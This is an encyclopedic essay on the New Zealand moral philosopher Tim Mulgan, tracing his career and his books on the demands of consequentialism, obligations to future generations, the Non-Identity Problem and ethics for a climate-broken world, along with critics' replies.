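# Tim Mulgan: the career and books of a moral philosopher of future generations

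## Education, academic posts and the doctoral thesis

Tim Mulgan is a New Zealand moral philosopher who writes mainly about what living people owe to future generations. He also works in the philosophy of religion. He has held chairs at the University of St Andrews in Scotland and the University of Auckland. In his undated St Andrews staff profile, *Prof Tim Mulgan*, he sums up his research in two questions: "Is there a God? What do we owe to future people?"

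Mulgan grew up in Dunedin and studied philosophy at the University of Otago, where he wrote an honours dissertation on consequentialism in 1990. He went to Wolfson College, Oxford, on a Commonwealth Scholarship for a doctorate on what affluent people owe to distant strangers. In his thesis, *The Demands of Consequentialism* (1994), he names Derek Parfit as his principal supervisor and thanks Roger Crisp and Bernard Williams for also supervising him. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) had done much to create the modern philosophy of future generations, and Williams was a leading critic of utilitarianism.

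After Oxford, Mulgan taught at Otago. By 2003 he was teaching at Auckland, where a first-year course on arguments for the existence of God gave him the idea for a later book. St Andrews appointed him Professor of Moral and Political Philosophy in 2005. By December 2022 he was a professor in Auckland's School of Humanities and kept a part-time position at St Andrews, according to the University of Auckland's *Life, the universe and everything* (2022). He has edited *The Philosophical Quarterly*, a leading journal, and held a Laurance Rockefeller Fellowship at Princeton. In 2022 the Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's national academy, awarded him its Humanities Aronui Medal. In its citation, the society praised his "prolific, original, and influential contributions" to moral philosophy, political philosophy and the philosophy of religion, and said that the search for a convincing ethics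 of the future unifies them.

The University of Auckland counted six sole-authored monographs at that date, and PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, lists another from 2024. The main titles are:

- *The Demands of Consequentialism* (2001), on how much morality can ask of affluent people
- *Future People* (2006), on obligations to later generations
- *Ethics for a Broken World* (2011), which imagines philosophy after a climate catastrophe
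- *Purpose in the Universe* (2015), on the idea that the universe has a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant
- *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024), set among people who know that humanity will die out in about two hundred years

### Affluent's Tale

The first of these books has the same title as the thesis and addresses the same problem. Consequentialists judge acts, rules or motives by how good their consequences are; utilitarians are consequentialists who count only well-being. In the simplest form of consequentialism, the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Mulgan tested that idea on a story he called Affluent's Tale. Affluent is a well-off citizen of a rich country who already gives a good deal to charity. She can afford to donate to a reputable aid organisation or pay for her children's music lessons, but not both. She buys the lessons because she loves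 her children, though she knows that a donation would have done far more good.

On the simple view, Affluent acts wrongly, and she would act wrongly again with each later cheque. The Demandingness Objection is that consequentialism leaves people too little time, money and energy for their own lives. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of the 2001 book *The Demands of Consequentialism* called a plausible consequentialism that escapes the objection "a kind of grail" for people drawn to the theory.

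Mulgan wanted a theory that stayed close to consequentialism but limited what it demanded of Affluent. He spent little time on the quickest replies. Rejecting consequentialism would mean turning to rival theories that have troubles of their own. Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan accept that morality is very demanding, but Mulgan found the idea of a limit too compelling to agree. He also did not think that Affluent could do as much good by spending the money at home, given how effective the best aid agencies are.

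### Why blameless wrongdoing does not excuse her

Parfit gave the example of a woman named Clare, who can either give her own child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She chooses her child out of love. Her act is wrong because she could have done something better. But nearly all of the best sets of motives include strong love for one's children, and Clare would have made things worse overall if she had rid herself of that love. She therefore deserves no blame, and Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing.

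Mulgan denied that Affluent could use the excuse, because her motives are not the best available to her. In a world with so much poverty, a more impartial Affluent would give large sums every year, and strangers would gain far more than her family lost. She also cannot claim to have been caught by surprise, since charities ask for donations all the time. She might answer that becoming more impartial would have made her listless and useless. Mulgan doubted this, and thought that even if it were true, morality would then require as much of each person as her psychology could bear. By the same reasoning, almost no affluent person could choose to become a parent without blame, because she would have done more good by spending the same years and money on strangers.

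His second objection, which he credited to Parfit, concerns a warlord who sets out to rule the world. Her atrocities frighten other countries into a lasting cooperation that later stops several worse tyrants, so the world would have gone worse if she had been peaceful. If we decide whether a motive deserves blame by the effects of having it, the warlord is blameless. Considering the effects she expected instead avoids this conclusion in the ordinary version of the story, but not in one where she foresees the good result and fights on for selfish reasons.

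### Rules, fair shares and doing enough

The other theories in the first half of the thesis are meant to show that Affluent may do nothing wrong at all, not just to excuse her. One is Brad Hooker's form of rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it fits the moral code that would have the best results if nearly everyone grew up accepting it. Hooker suggested that there might be enough to feed the world if every well-off person gave perhaps ten per cent of their income, which is not an unreasonable demand.

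Mulgan accepted that ten per cent was reasonable but rejected Hooker's way of arriving at it. Suppose ten per cent from everyone is the best response when 50 million people are starving. If only one million are starving, a fiftieth of that is enough, and Affluent owes 0.2 per cent. If 2,500 million are starving, she owes nearly everything she has. Yet her cheque does the same good in all three cases, and most other rich people will give little in any of them. Mulgan called this the Wrong Facts Objection, because Affluent would have to look up global statistics that have no bearing on what her money can achieve. Hooker replied that nobody could teach a whole population a rule as severe as the one for 2,500 million. That may reduce what Affluent owes in the most demanding case, but it doesn't change the 0.2 per cent, since a rule requiring so little would be very easy to teach.

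Liam Murphy proposed that nobody need sacrifice more than would be best if everyone did their part. His proposal faces the same difficulty about numbers, and another besides. If a famine exists only because rich countries ignored it, full compliance would have prevented it, so Affluent's share of the relief is zero. Murphy could accept such results, because he thinks of beneficence as a shared project. Mulgan thought this picture suited projects that benefit all their contributors, but not famine relief, where a shortfall harms the starving rather than the contributors. He admitted having "no knock-down argument" against anyone who still found Murphy's picture natural. This concession also weakens his case against Hooker, whose rule likewise divides a common burden.

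Michael Slote held that an agent may stop once she has done enough good, even when she knows that she could do more. Mulgan objected with the example of Achilles, who is locked in a room with a keypad. When Achilles types a number, that many people escape poverty and the door opens. A large number takes no more effort than a small one, yet Achilles types one well short of the number of people in poverty and explains that it was good enough. Nobody would accept this. Mulgan concluded that "enough" is appealing when it refers to effort. A doctor may rest while patients are waiting if she is exhausted, but not if she is still fresh, even if she has treated twice as many patients as an exhausted colleague. The theory that Affluent needs must therefore take account of what the giver sacrifices.

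### Scheffler's prerogative

Samuel Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative permits an agent to give her own interests extra weight, within a limit, against the good of others. A multiplier, M, sets the limit. She may do what she prefers unless some alternative would be better overall and the loss to others from her choice would be more than M times her own loss from the alternative.

Mulgan used an example to show why the words "some alternative" matter. A woman can give away all her money, producing 100 units of good at a sacrifice of 10; most of it, producing 99 at a sacrifice of 1; or none, producing 50 at no sacrifice. Let M be six. If she had to compare giving nothing only with giving everything, she could keep her money, because the extra 50 units of good would be only five times her sacrifice. But Scheffler's rule also compares giving nothing with giving most, which would produce 49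 more units of good at a sacrifice of 1, so she may not keep everything. She may stop at giving most, since giving the rest would mean sacrificing 9 more units to produce one more unit of good.

Mulgan thought this was the right result, and that Scheffler's theory came closer to ordinary moral intuition than any other he examined. He still rejected it as it stood, for two reasons. Suppose that Oxfam, the charity, becomes ten times as effective. With a fixed multiplier, Affluent must keep giving until giving another dollar would hurt her ten times as much as the last dollar she had to give before. If Oxfam becomes a tenth as effective, she may keep things that matter only a tenth as much to her as those she could keep before. Mulgan agreed that effectiveness should make some difference, but not this much.

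The other reason came from Kagan, who argued that if I may spend $10,000 on myself and let a stranger die, then a rule that looks only at costs and benefits may also let me kill my uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler answered that killing usually harms the killer far more than losing $10,000 would, through horror and damage to his character. Mulgan pointed out that some killers feel no horror, and that harm to the killer is in any case an odd main reason for not killing one's uncle.

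### Non-proportionality

Mulgan's own remedy was to break the fixed ratios. He began with wrongness itself. Suppose that Affluent could save ten lives with the best possible donation, one life with a donation of a tenth of her income, and none by giving nothing. If wrongness is proportional to the good forgone, giving a tenth is ninety per cent as wrong as giving nothing, because it leaves nine lives unsaved out of ten. On what Mulgan called the Decreasing Thesis, the first life saved counts for more than the tenth, so the modest donation can be much less wrong than none. (His first verbal definition, on which each further unit of good forgone adds less wrongness than the one before, would give the opposite result. His formal condition and his treatment of Affluent follow the version described here.)

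This lets a consequentialist judge Affluent less harshly, but it ignores how much the agent would have to sacrifice. A man who saves 400 people when he could as easily have saved 401 would count as acting less wrongly than a man who saves nobody because saving one person would require a great sacrifice. Mulgan therefore applied the same device to Scheffler's prerogative, replacing the constant multiplier with one that rises as the agent sacrifices more, so that each further unit of sacrifice counts for more.

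His worked example has three options, here labelled as gifts. In the last column, the first ten units of cost count double and each later unit counts fivefold.

| Gift | Good produced | Cost to giver | Weighted cost, M = 2 | Weighted cost, M = 3 | Weighted cost, rising weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 17 | 34 | 51 | 55 |
| Middling | 75 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Small | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

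The giver may stop at the small gift only if the weighted cost of each larger gift at least matches the extra good it would do, which is 50 units for the large gift and 25 for the middling one. With M at 2, both costs are too low, so she may not stop there. With M at 3, both are high enough, so she may. Under the rising weights, she can refuse the large gift, since its cost of 55 exceeds 50, but not the middling one, since its cost of 20 is less than 25. She must give the middling amount but may stop there, because the last seven units of cost weigh 35 against a further 25 units of good. No fixed multiplier produces this result, because M would have to be about 3.6 to excuse her from the last step, and at that level she could also refuse the first.

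The figures make the new rule look a little better than it is. In the table, the second 25 units of good require a smaller sacrifice from the giver than the first 25, whereas Mulgan elsewhere assumed that each extra dollar hurts more than the one before. When sacrifices grow like this, a fixed multiplier can also let the giver stop in the middle, as it did for the woman who gave away most of her money. The Oxfam case is the better argument for rising weights. When the charity becomes ten times as effective, Affluent must still give more, but she reaches her limit sooner. If the weight on her sacrifices has doubled by then, a dollar that hurts five times as much counts ten times as much, and she can stop.

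A critic could still describe a charity so effective that Affluent's burden rises tenfold. Mulgan replied that this would be a reason to adjust the weights, and that if any pattern of demands is intuitively acceptable, some set of weights must fit it. That is true, but it makes the theory hard to refute and less explanatory, because weights chosen to match our intuitions cannot also explain why those intuitions are right. Kagan's objection also survives, as Mulgan acknowledged, and a complete theory might need a separate constraint on killing for personal gain.

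In the last chapter he returned to blame. He argued that to judge Affluent's character, we should ask what sort of person would have given everything to Oxfam. She would probably have loved her children less and treated them worse on the many occasions when they needed affection. This counts in the real Affluent's favour and reduces her blame, but does not remove it.

Mulgan described the second half of the thesis as too sketchy to amount to a detailed moral theory. He concluded only that the best consequentialist theory would very likely contain some non-proportional elements, and that it was too early to assume consequentialists could never answer the Demandingness Objection. While at Otago, he published the revised prerogative in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (Mulgan 1997), and he returned to the wider problem in his 2001 book.

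## From distant strangers to future people: the books of 2001 and 2006

Seven years after the thesis, Mulgan published *The Demands of Consequentialism* as a book. In the first half he again examined other consequentialists' answers to the Demandingness Objection and rejected them. In the second half he set out a much fuller theory of his own, which he called combined consequentialism.

Mulgan relies on the Wrong Facts Objection more in the book than he did in the thesis. Rahul Kumar, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, noted that Mulgan used it against every main rival except Slote. Besides the burden of looking up statistics, Kumar pointed out a problem with planning. If Affluent's duty depends on the number of people starving and the number of other donors, she cannot commit herself to anything for long, because her duty may change with next year's figures. Her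 only sensible plan is to stand ready for whatever duty turns up, which is exactly the kind of life Hooker and the others had set out to free her from.

### Needs, goals and two realms

Mulgan built his own theory on a distinction between two parts of well-being, needs and goals. Needs are what a person must have to act as an agent at all, such as food, shelter and freedom from suffering. It doesn't matter how she gets them; a meal from an aid agency feeds her as well as one she cooked herself. But achieving a goal improves her life only if she chose the goal freely, or at least wholeheartedly endorses it, and reached it through her own activity. A donor cannot give her the experience of having raised her own children well. Other people can only create good conditions for her to choose and pursue her goals.

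Mulgan then divided moral choices into realms with different principles. Simple consequentialism applies in the realm of necessity, where we deal with people outside our moral community who lack the basic means to act as agents. Rule consequentialism applies in the realm of reciprocity, where we deal with fellow members who can pursue goals of their own. A version of Scheffler's prerogative settles conflicts between the two.

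Kumar's example of such a conflict is a holiday in Tuscany. The traveller compares the good her money could do at Oxfam with her loss from giving up the trip, multiplied by a fixed number. In the thesis, Mulgan had made this multiplier rise with the sacrifice. In Kumar's account of the book, it is fixed again, and Mulgan departs from Scheffler by having the traveller measure her loss from her own point of view. Her loss then includes a goal she had chosen for herself as well as a pleasant fortnight.

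Kumar admired much of this but thought the theory no less demanding than its rivals. He argued that people in the realm of necessity could lead autonomous lives too if they had food and shelter. If the aim is for history to go as well as possible, it is hard to see what is wrong with asking the present rich for huge sacrifices that would lead to a world without avoidable suffering, in which more people than ever pursue their own goals. Kumar thought the problem was that Mulgan valued autonomy only as a part of well-being. He argued that autonomy can limit what others may ask of us only if it comes first, and that this requires giving up the idea that morality ultimately aims at well-being. He preferred a view like T. M. Scanlon's, on which morality is about respecting each other as people capable of governing their own lives.

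The two realms answer part of this objection. They explain why Affluent loses more than money, and why a world in which everybody always served other people's needs would lack much of what makes life good. But the sacrifice Kumar describes is temporary and makes more successful goals possible than it destroys, so the distinction between needs and goals cannot rule it out. Only the multiplier can, and the case for it rests on our intuitions about what is reasonable to ask of people.

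### Having a child or giving to Oxfam

In Kumar's example, many of the people who gain from the sacrifice do not exist yet. Once consequentialists count such people, the moral demands increase and affect the decision to have children more. Mulgan had already noted in his thesis that would-be parents could do more good by helping strangers. The philosopher Mary Warnock, a former Mistress of Girton College, Cambridge, gave an example in *Horizons of moral duties* (2006), a Times Higher Education review of Mulgan's next book. Instead of having children, a woman might train as a doctor and spend her life treating people with AIDS in Africa.

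Simple consequentialism would also require a couple to have a child, whether or not they wanted one, if they could do nothing better with their time and money than raise a happy child. A happy child adds well-being to the world, and many consequentialists hold the total view, on which the value of an outcome depends only on how much well-being it contains, not on how that well-being is spread among people. Mulgan thought that simple consequentialism would more often require affluent people not to have children.

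In *Future People* (2006), Mulgan tried to deal with both demands at once. Hooker had made only a few brief remarks about future generations. Mulgan could find no detailed rule-consequentialist account of reproduction or of justice between generations, so he developed one in the book.

### Wilma and the Non-Identity Problem

Future people also pose problems for theories that have nothing to do with maximising the good. David Boonin, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, illustrates this with the case of Wilma, which opens a symposium on his work in *Law, Ethics and Philosophy* (2019). Wilma wants a child. Her doctor tells her that if she conceives now, the child will have an irreversible disability, which in most discussions of the case is blindness. The child's life will be harder but clearly worth living. If Wilma first takes a pill every day for two months, she will have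 a healthy child. The pill is free and has no side effects, but she finds it a nuisance, so she throws the packet away, conceives at once and has a daughter, Pebbles.

Most people think that Wilma has done something wrong, but the obvious explanation, that she harmed Pebbles, is hard to defend. A child conceived two months later, whom Boonin calls Rocks, would have come from a different egg and sperm, and Pebbles would never have existed. Since Pebbles's life is worth living, Wilma does not seem to have made her worse off. This is the Non-Identity Problem, and it applies to governments as well as to parents, because a policy that changes when people meet and have children also changes who comes into existence. A wasteful generation may therefore leave behind a poorer world in which nobody would have been better off under a thriftier policy.

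### Three intuitions

Mulgan began the argument of *Future People* with judgements that he called decisive, meaning that any acceptable moral theory must respect them. There are three:

- It is wrong to create, for no good reason, a child whose life contains nothing but suffering.
- It is wrong for the present generation to cause great suffering to later generations for no good reason.
- People have no general obligation to have children, and no general obligation not to.

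In *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity* (2009), a chapter written partly in reply to reviewers, Mulgan contrasted decisive intuitions with "distinguishing" ones, on which reasonable theories differ.

His next premise was that contract theories fail the first two tests. In these theories, moral principles come from an agreement that people make, or would make. Mulgan took them to be person-affecting, meaning that an act can be wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. If we cannot compare existing with never existing, no such theory can condemn the creation of any child, however terrible its life. Contracts also depend on reciprocity, and people living two centuries from now can do nothing for us. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, avoided this problem by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. Mulgan thought this assumption was ad hoc and its results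 unpredictable.

In her review of *Future People*, Rivka Weinberg (2006) agreed with Mulgan about Rawls's supposition but not about non-identity. She pointed out that a theory like Rawls's doesn't need an identified victim, because it compares how people fare under different sets of principles, whoever those people turn out to be. A child can then complain that her parents broke a just principle without claiming that she would otherwise have been better off. Weinberg suggested asking which rules a person would choose if she had to both be born and have children under them. Such a person would want protection from reckless parents, but not rules so strict that she could hardly become a parent herself.

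This is a serious objection, and by 2009 Mulgan had largely conceded it. He said he would assume that some person-affecting theories did respect the decisive intuitions. In his example of how they might, an airline refuses to let a man board because of his race, and the plane crashes. The airline has wronged him even though its refusal saved his life. Consequentialists now had to show that they could offer something extra, and Mulgan proposed the case of Betty, who can have a child in summer or in winter. The winter child would have a good life and the summer child a better one. Betty doesn't mind either way and picks winter on a whim. Consequentialists can explain why many of us think she has chosen badly, but a theory that needs a wronged individual can't easily do so. The example doesn't clearly count against Weinberg, though, who could compare the children born under a rule of choosing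 summer with those born under a rule of choosing on a whim.

Simple consequentialism easily passes the first two tests but fails the third, because it leaves people almost no freedom over whether to have children. Mulgan first treated this as another case of excessive demands. After criticism from the philosopher Melinda Roberts, he conceded that this emphasis had been misleading, and used two cases to show what it missed. Mary and Martha each spend money on themselves. Mary could have helped poor people who already exist, and Martha could have created a new happy person, with the same gain in total well-being. Simple consequentialism implies that they acted equally wrongly. Most of us think Mary is open to criticism in a way that Martha is not, even though the demand on each was the same. Mulgan concluded that the underlying fault was impersonality, since simple consequentialism counts well-being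 regardless of whose it is.

### The cost of teaching a rule

In *Future People* Mulgan based his rule consequentialism on Hooker's, and compared moral codes by the well-being expected if each new generation learned them. He assumed that parents, teachers and the wider culture pass a code on in the usual way. He counted the burden of teaching a code to children but not the burden of converting adults who hold another morality, which allows rules quite unlike ours.

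The first two intuitions follow quickly. A code that let people create miserable children, or ruin the lives of later generations, for no good reason would not produce the most well-being. The best code also would not contain the simple principle that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Suppose someone hides a bomb in a forest, set to explode in two hundred years, and hiding it changes who will be alive by then. We have already learned to condemn this, so people can evidently learn something better than the simple principle.

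For the third intuition, Mulgan borrowed Hooker's point that a rule consequentialist should ask what would happen if everybody felt free not to have children, rather than if nobody had them. Humanity would die out if nobody had children, but plenty of people want them and would have them anyway. Mulgan added an argument in the manner of John Stuart Mill, that people's lives generally go better when they make their own major decisions. He used empirical studies made prominent by the economist Amartya Sen to argue that reproductive freedom does not threaten humanity's survival. He also held that no human population could successfully learn a rule requiring people to sacrifice all their own interests to those of future people.

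The demographic premise may not hold everywhere. Mosquera (2022) argues in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations* that if people freely choose to have very few children, a population cannot grow and may eventually go extinct. She sees a corresponding problem if they choose to have too many.

Weinberg objected that Mulgan invoked the burdens of teaching throughout the book without measuring them. Children raised from the start on a demanding morality, she argued, might not find it hard to accept, and might even find it obvious. If they did find it hard, the results could still be worth the effort. She added that it is "not especially surprising" for a theory that rejects counter-intuitive rules to agree with our intuitions. Warnock made this last point more mildly in Times Higher Education, writing that the theory, stated baldly, could look like "nothing but an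 assertion of commonsense morality". She thought that up to a point Mulgan wouldn't mind, because he wanted to justify everyday intuitions rather than replace them.

Mulgan replied in 2009 that morality is for creatures like us. We can imagine perfect calculating machines for whom simple consequentialism would be the best code, and creatures so indifferent to the future that teaching them to care about it would backfire. Human beings are neither, and he saw no reason why an ethic for humans should ignore this. The difficulty of teaching a code measures how well it suits the people who have to live by it. He added that if we found a community that was clearly flourishing better than ours under a different code, we should try to adopt its views.

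This is a good answer to the charge that he had introduced the burden of teaching a moral code just to get comfortable results. But it doesn't compare the burden of teaching a more demanding code with what that code would achieve, as Weinberg asked. The lack of known communities that live by such a code is weak evidence, since few have tried.

Mulgan used the same appeal to human psychology to reach a middle position on non-identity. He imagined two women, Debbie and Sally, who each choose on a whim to have a child in winter, knowing that a child born in summer would have a better life. Because of their different medical conditions, Debbie's summer child would have been a different person, while Sally's would have been the same one. Parfit held that this difference in identity doesn't matter morally. Mulgan thought that human beings could never fully absorb Parfit's view, because we learn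 morality through dealings with particular people. He suggested that Debbie has good reasons to wait for summer and that Sally perhaps has additional ones.

### The Flexible Lexical Rule

Mulgan limited the freedom to have children by using what he called the lexical level. One good is lexically more valuable than another if, once we have enough of the first, no amount of the second can make up for a significant loss of the first. He suggested that lives can differ in this way. Above the lexical level, a person successfully pursues worthwhile goals within a community. Because goals take shape in a particular society, the level varies between cultures, within limits.

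Under Mulgan's Flexible Lexical Rule, people may choose whether to have children, as long as they are reasonably sure that the child will live above the lexical level and very sure that its life will be worth living. Weinberg thought many people would find this reasonable, but wondered whether arguing for it directly would have been more persuasive than arguing from rule consequentialism.

Wilma is a hard case for the rule. If Pebbles had a condition that left her contented but unable ever to form goals of her own, the rule would forbid Wilma to conceive her, even though Pebbles would have no reason to regret being alive. This is an advance on theories that require a victim. But a blind person can pursue worthwhile goals successfully, at least in a society that makes reasonable provision for her. So in Boonin's version of the story, Pebbles probably lives above the lexical level, and the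 rule lets Wilma do as she likes. In 2006 Mulgan accepted that parents need not create the happiest child they can. Three years later he said he was unsure whether the best code would condemn choices like Betty's, in which a better result would have required no sacrifice. He thought the answer depended on whether people raised on that code would find it natural to treat possible children as they treat existing ones.

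### Dividing morality again

In the later chapters of *Future People*, Mulgan turned from individual parents to public policy and relations between countries. He found that rule consequentialism worked less well there, because many people do not follow the ideal code and so leave more for those who do. Outside reproduction, he thought this asked too much of those who comply. He therefore returned to the two realms of his earlier book. Decisions about having children belong to the realm of reciprocity, where rule consequentialism applies. The needs of distant generations outside our own moral community belong to the realm of necessity, under simple consequentialism. Mulgan conceded that duties to later members of our own community fall partly into both realms, since they cannot repay us but will inherit our moral code.

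Weinberg reasonably asked why Mulgan could not solve this problem by appealing to the difficulty of teaching a rule, as he had with so many others in the book. If people cannot learn a rule that takes nearly everything from them, they cannot learn it any better when their neighbours break it. Moving distant generations into the realm of necessity also brings back the difficulty that Mulgan started with, because those generations may be very large and simple consequentialism sets no limit on what they can claim. Warnock took the two realms to mean that paying for a child's piano lessons will generally take priority over sending the money to Oxfam. This verdict is more lenient than the one Affluent received in the thesis, and it depends entirely on how much weight the prerogative gives to the parent's own goals, since simple consequentialism alone would favour Oxfam.

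### Second thoughts about reproductive freedom

Boonin thinks Wilma does nothing wrong. He argues that her act harms nobody, that an act which harms nobody wrongs nobody, and that an act which wrongs nobody is not wrong. In *How Rule Consequentialism Avoids Boonin's Implausible Conclusion*, Mulgan (2019) rejected the last step, and in doing so gave up part of his 2006 position. He now thought that the ideal code must also work in harsh futures, including some in which humanity survives only if people have children they do not want. A generation brought up to believe in reproductive freedom might refuse. The code should therefore contain no presumption in favour of that freedom and should include a stronger duty to improve future well-being. Someone raised on it would need a better reason than avoiding a daily pill to have Pebbles instead of Rocks.

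A more flexible code could restrict people's freedom only in emergencies and let Wilma skip the pill. Mulgan objected that complicated codes are harder to teach, that an emergency might take people by surprise, and that Wilma's freedom to skip the pill is too small a benefit to justify these risks.

Mulgan still had to avoid condemning too many other people. Boonin gives the example of a woman who can only have blind children. Mulgan could allow her to have one, because she cannot give a child a better life. Another of Boonin's examples is Jane, who has two children and slightly prefers not to have a third, although it would be as happy as Rocks. Mulgan first answered that a duty to have an unwanted child is a far heavier burden than a duty to have one child instead of another, so only extreme circumstances could require Jane to have a third.

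Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, replied that if there is no presumption of reproductive freedom, it is unclear why the loss of that freedom should count in Jane's favour. And if Jane can learn a code that tells her to act differently in extreme circumstances, so can Wilma. He added that the stricter demands would extend beyond reproduction. When survival is at stake, what people eat, study and do with their leisure may matter as well, so they could hardly ever do something less than the best just because they wanted to. Boonin allowed that such a theory might be true, but he did not think it solved the Non-Identity Problem, because it was harder to believe than the claim that Wilma does nothing wrong.

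The point about Jane and Wilma is the strongest of these. Mulgan argues against a flexible code on the grounds that people are bad at recognising emergencies, but his defence of Jane assumes that they are good at it. His other answer avoids this inconsistency by suggesting that Jane might not be free to choose after all, because she ought not to have a third child when the same resources could do much more good elsewhere. But in 2006 he had held that every acceptable theory must respect the judgement that there is no general obligation not to have children. He had since said that he only ever called intuitions decisive provisionally, and in Jane's case he was now willing to consider giving this one up.

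## Philosophy after a climate catastrophe, and other possible futures

When Mulgan revised his view of reproductive freedom in 2019, he had been writing about harsh futures for nearly a decade. He explained why in *Utilitarianism for a broken future* (2010), a report to the Club of Amsterdam. Until very recently, he wrote, moral philosophers had concentrated on dealings between people alive at the same time and treated later generations as an afterthought. Rawls, for example, gave justice between generations about ten pages of *A Theory of Justice*. Philosophers could do this because they assumed that later generations would be better off. On this view, if living people look after themselves and pass on a thriving economy and stable democratic institutions, their descendants benefit too, so the interests of the two groups never conflict.

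Climate change makes the assumption doubtful. Mulgan took the term "favourable conditions" from Rawls. It means that a society can meet all basic needs without giving up basic liberties. A broken world no longer has these conditions. Food and drinkable water run short, extreme weather is common, some regions are uninhabitable, and each generation is worse off than the last. Mulgan claimed that human behaviour may produce something like this at some point, and that nobody can reasonably be confident that it won't, but he did not predict that it would.

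He also thought our own world might already be broken in a wider sense. Humanity can currently meet the needs of everyone alive. But if future people matter as much as we do, we should compare the needs of all generations with the resources available to all of them, and those resources may not be enough.

In *Future People*, Mulgan asked what we owe to our descendants, and he later asked how they would judge us. In *Answering to Future People* (2018), he observed that our everyday sense of responsibility often comes from having to justify ourselves to particular people we have harmed or wronged. Distant generations cannot confront us like this, so he imagined people in a broken future who could.

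The Non-Identity Problem makes it hard for most of these accusers to complain that our emissions made them worse off. But they can still object that we could have left a better world to whoever came after us, and utilitarians can accept that objection without modification.

### Lectures on the affluent age

Apart from a three-page preface in Mulgan's own voice, *Ethics for a Broken World* (2011) is a fictional transcript of lectures, as Stephen Nathanson explained in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The lecturer is an imaginary professor who teaches a course on ethics and political philosophy perhaps fifty or a hundred years from now. The course covers the philosophers of our own time, which the book calls the "affluent age".

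The device allowed Mulgan to be ruder about the present than academic philosophers usually are. When the professor discusses an example about a threat with a gun, a historical note explains what guns were and expresses amazement that affluent democracies let private citizens own them. The tone is often angry, and in the preface Mulgan asks, "if you broke somebody's world, how much sympathy would you expect?" The professor does, however, think it is too easy to dismiss affluent people as monsters who gleefully sacrificed the planet.

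Mulgan also wrote in the preface that the book is not mainly about climate change. One of his chief aims was to show that our moral and political ideals depend on circumstances that might have been different. Nathanson distinguished this view from ordinary relativism, which holds that morality varies with what people believe. Mulgan argued that different principles suit different conditions, and that the philosophers of the affluent age mistook principles suited to favourable conditions for universal ones.

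### Property when too little is left

The professor spends about fifty pages on Robert Nozick, more than on any other philosopher. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick defended very strong property rights. He held that people own what they justly acquired when nobody owned it, and what its owners freely transferred to them. In his best-known example, thousands of basketball fans each pay a little extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain becomes far richer than they are, but Nozick saw no injustice, because everybody paid willingly. Nathanson thought the long discussion was justified. If Nozick is right, governments may not impose the controls on production and consumption that would prevent a broken world, because they violate owners' rights.

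The professor's main reply is about how ownership begins. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that anyone who takes something unowned must leave enough for others. Nozick kept a version of this condition, called the Lockean proviso, which says that the taking must not make others worse off. In a broken world, too little is left. If "others" includes later generations, many original acquisitions were unjust, and later voluntary sales cannot give buyers a rightful claim, so Chamberlain's fans may have paid him with money that was never rightfully theirs.

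Locke's wording suits this argument better than Nozick's. A person in the broken world can truthfully say that her ancestors did not leave enough, but the Non-Identity Problem makes it harder for her to say that they made her worse off. A libertarian could use this difficulty to defend the original owners, but only by accepting that a generation may use up everything as long as it also changes who comes next.

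The professor also doubts that Nozick's principles lead to the society Nozick wanted. They appear to permit any arrangement people voluntarily accept, including one that severely limits their liberty, so people who agreed to strict collective control of food and water would not violate anyone's rights.

### The survival lottery

Rawls's theory needs more rebuilding, because he designed it for a society that can guarantee everybody's basic needs. Mulgan had already argued in the Club of Amsterdam report that a broken world could not recognise a universal right to subsistence. In his example, a hundred people have enough water for eighty. If they divided it equally, all would die, because each would get only four fifths of what a person needs to survive. Drawing lots would save eighty and give everyone an 80 per cent chance of living. Mulgan concluded that justice in such a world would mean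 a fair and equal chance of survival.

In the book, the people of the broken world have made this into an institution, which they call the survival lottery. It selects some people to die in order to adjust the population to the available resources. The professor compares it with the practice of Inuit communities that, on the professor's account, had to decide at the start of each winter who would stay alive until summer.

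In the fifteenth lecture, three students try to show that Rawls could have accepted the lottery. Rawls asked what principles people would choose in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own place in society. He then tested the result against our considered moral judgements, adjusting both until they agreed, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Most affluent readers would start from the judgement that a just society does not pick citizens to die, but the students start from the judgement that the lottery is reasonable and moral, and revise the original position to fit. They then ask which lottery people would choose behind the veil. Some might prefer a ticket offering a longer life with fewer resources, and others a shorter but more comfortable one.

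Rawls thought people in the original position should judge each arrangement by the worst position it might put them in. That rule would not settle the choice between equal shares and a lottery, because when there is too little water, the worst position under both is death. Comparing each person's chances would favour the lottery, but Rawls had tried to keep such calculations out of the original position.

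The students' success also casts doubt on the method. If they can redesign the original position until it supports a practice they grew up with, affluent people can do the same for theirs. Neither group would then have an independent reason to think its own practice just. This serves Mulgan's aim of showing that our ideals are contingent, but it leaves open whether the survival lottery is fair or only seems so to people who are used to it.

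### A lower threshold

In *Future People*, Mulgan used the lexical level to mark the point above which a person successfully pursues worthwhile goals. In the 2010 report he described it as something people project onto the world when they deliberate, rather than an objective fact about well-being. The level also depends on wealth, because people think they need more when they have more. People in a poorer future would therefore fall below our threshold long before they starved. They would presumably set a lower one, with more modest claims to health care and a shorter lifespan. They would have to, or Mulgan's Flexible Lexical Rule would forbid nearly all of them to have children.

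Mulgan then asked whether the present generation should lower its threshold too. Suppose we insist on seventy years of good health and the medical technology needed to provide it, and this leaves our descendants with only a reasonable chance of fifty years of moderate health. It is hard to see why we should have a right to seventy years if they do not. Or suppose that guaranteeing our own basic needs would force them to hold survival lotteries. Mulgan asked whether we could still insist on certain survival for ourselves, or should extend the lottery across generations and accept some of the risk. He left these questions to public deliberation.

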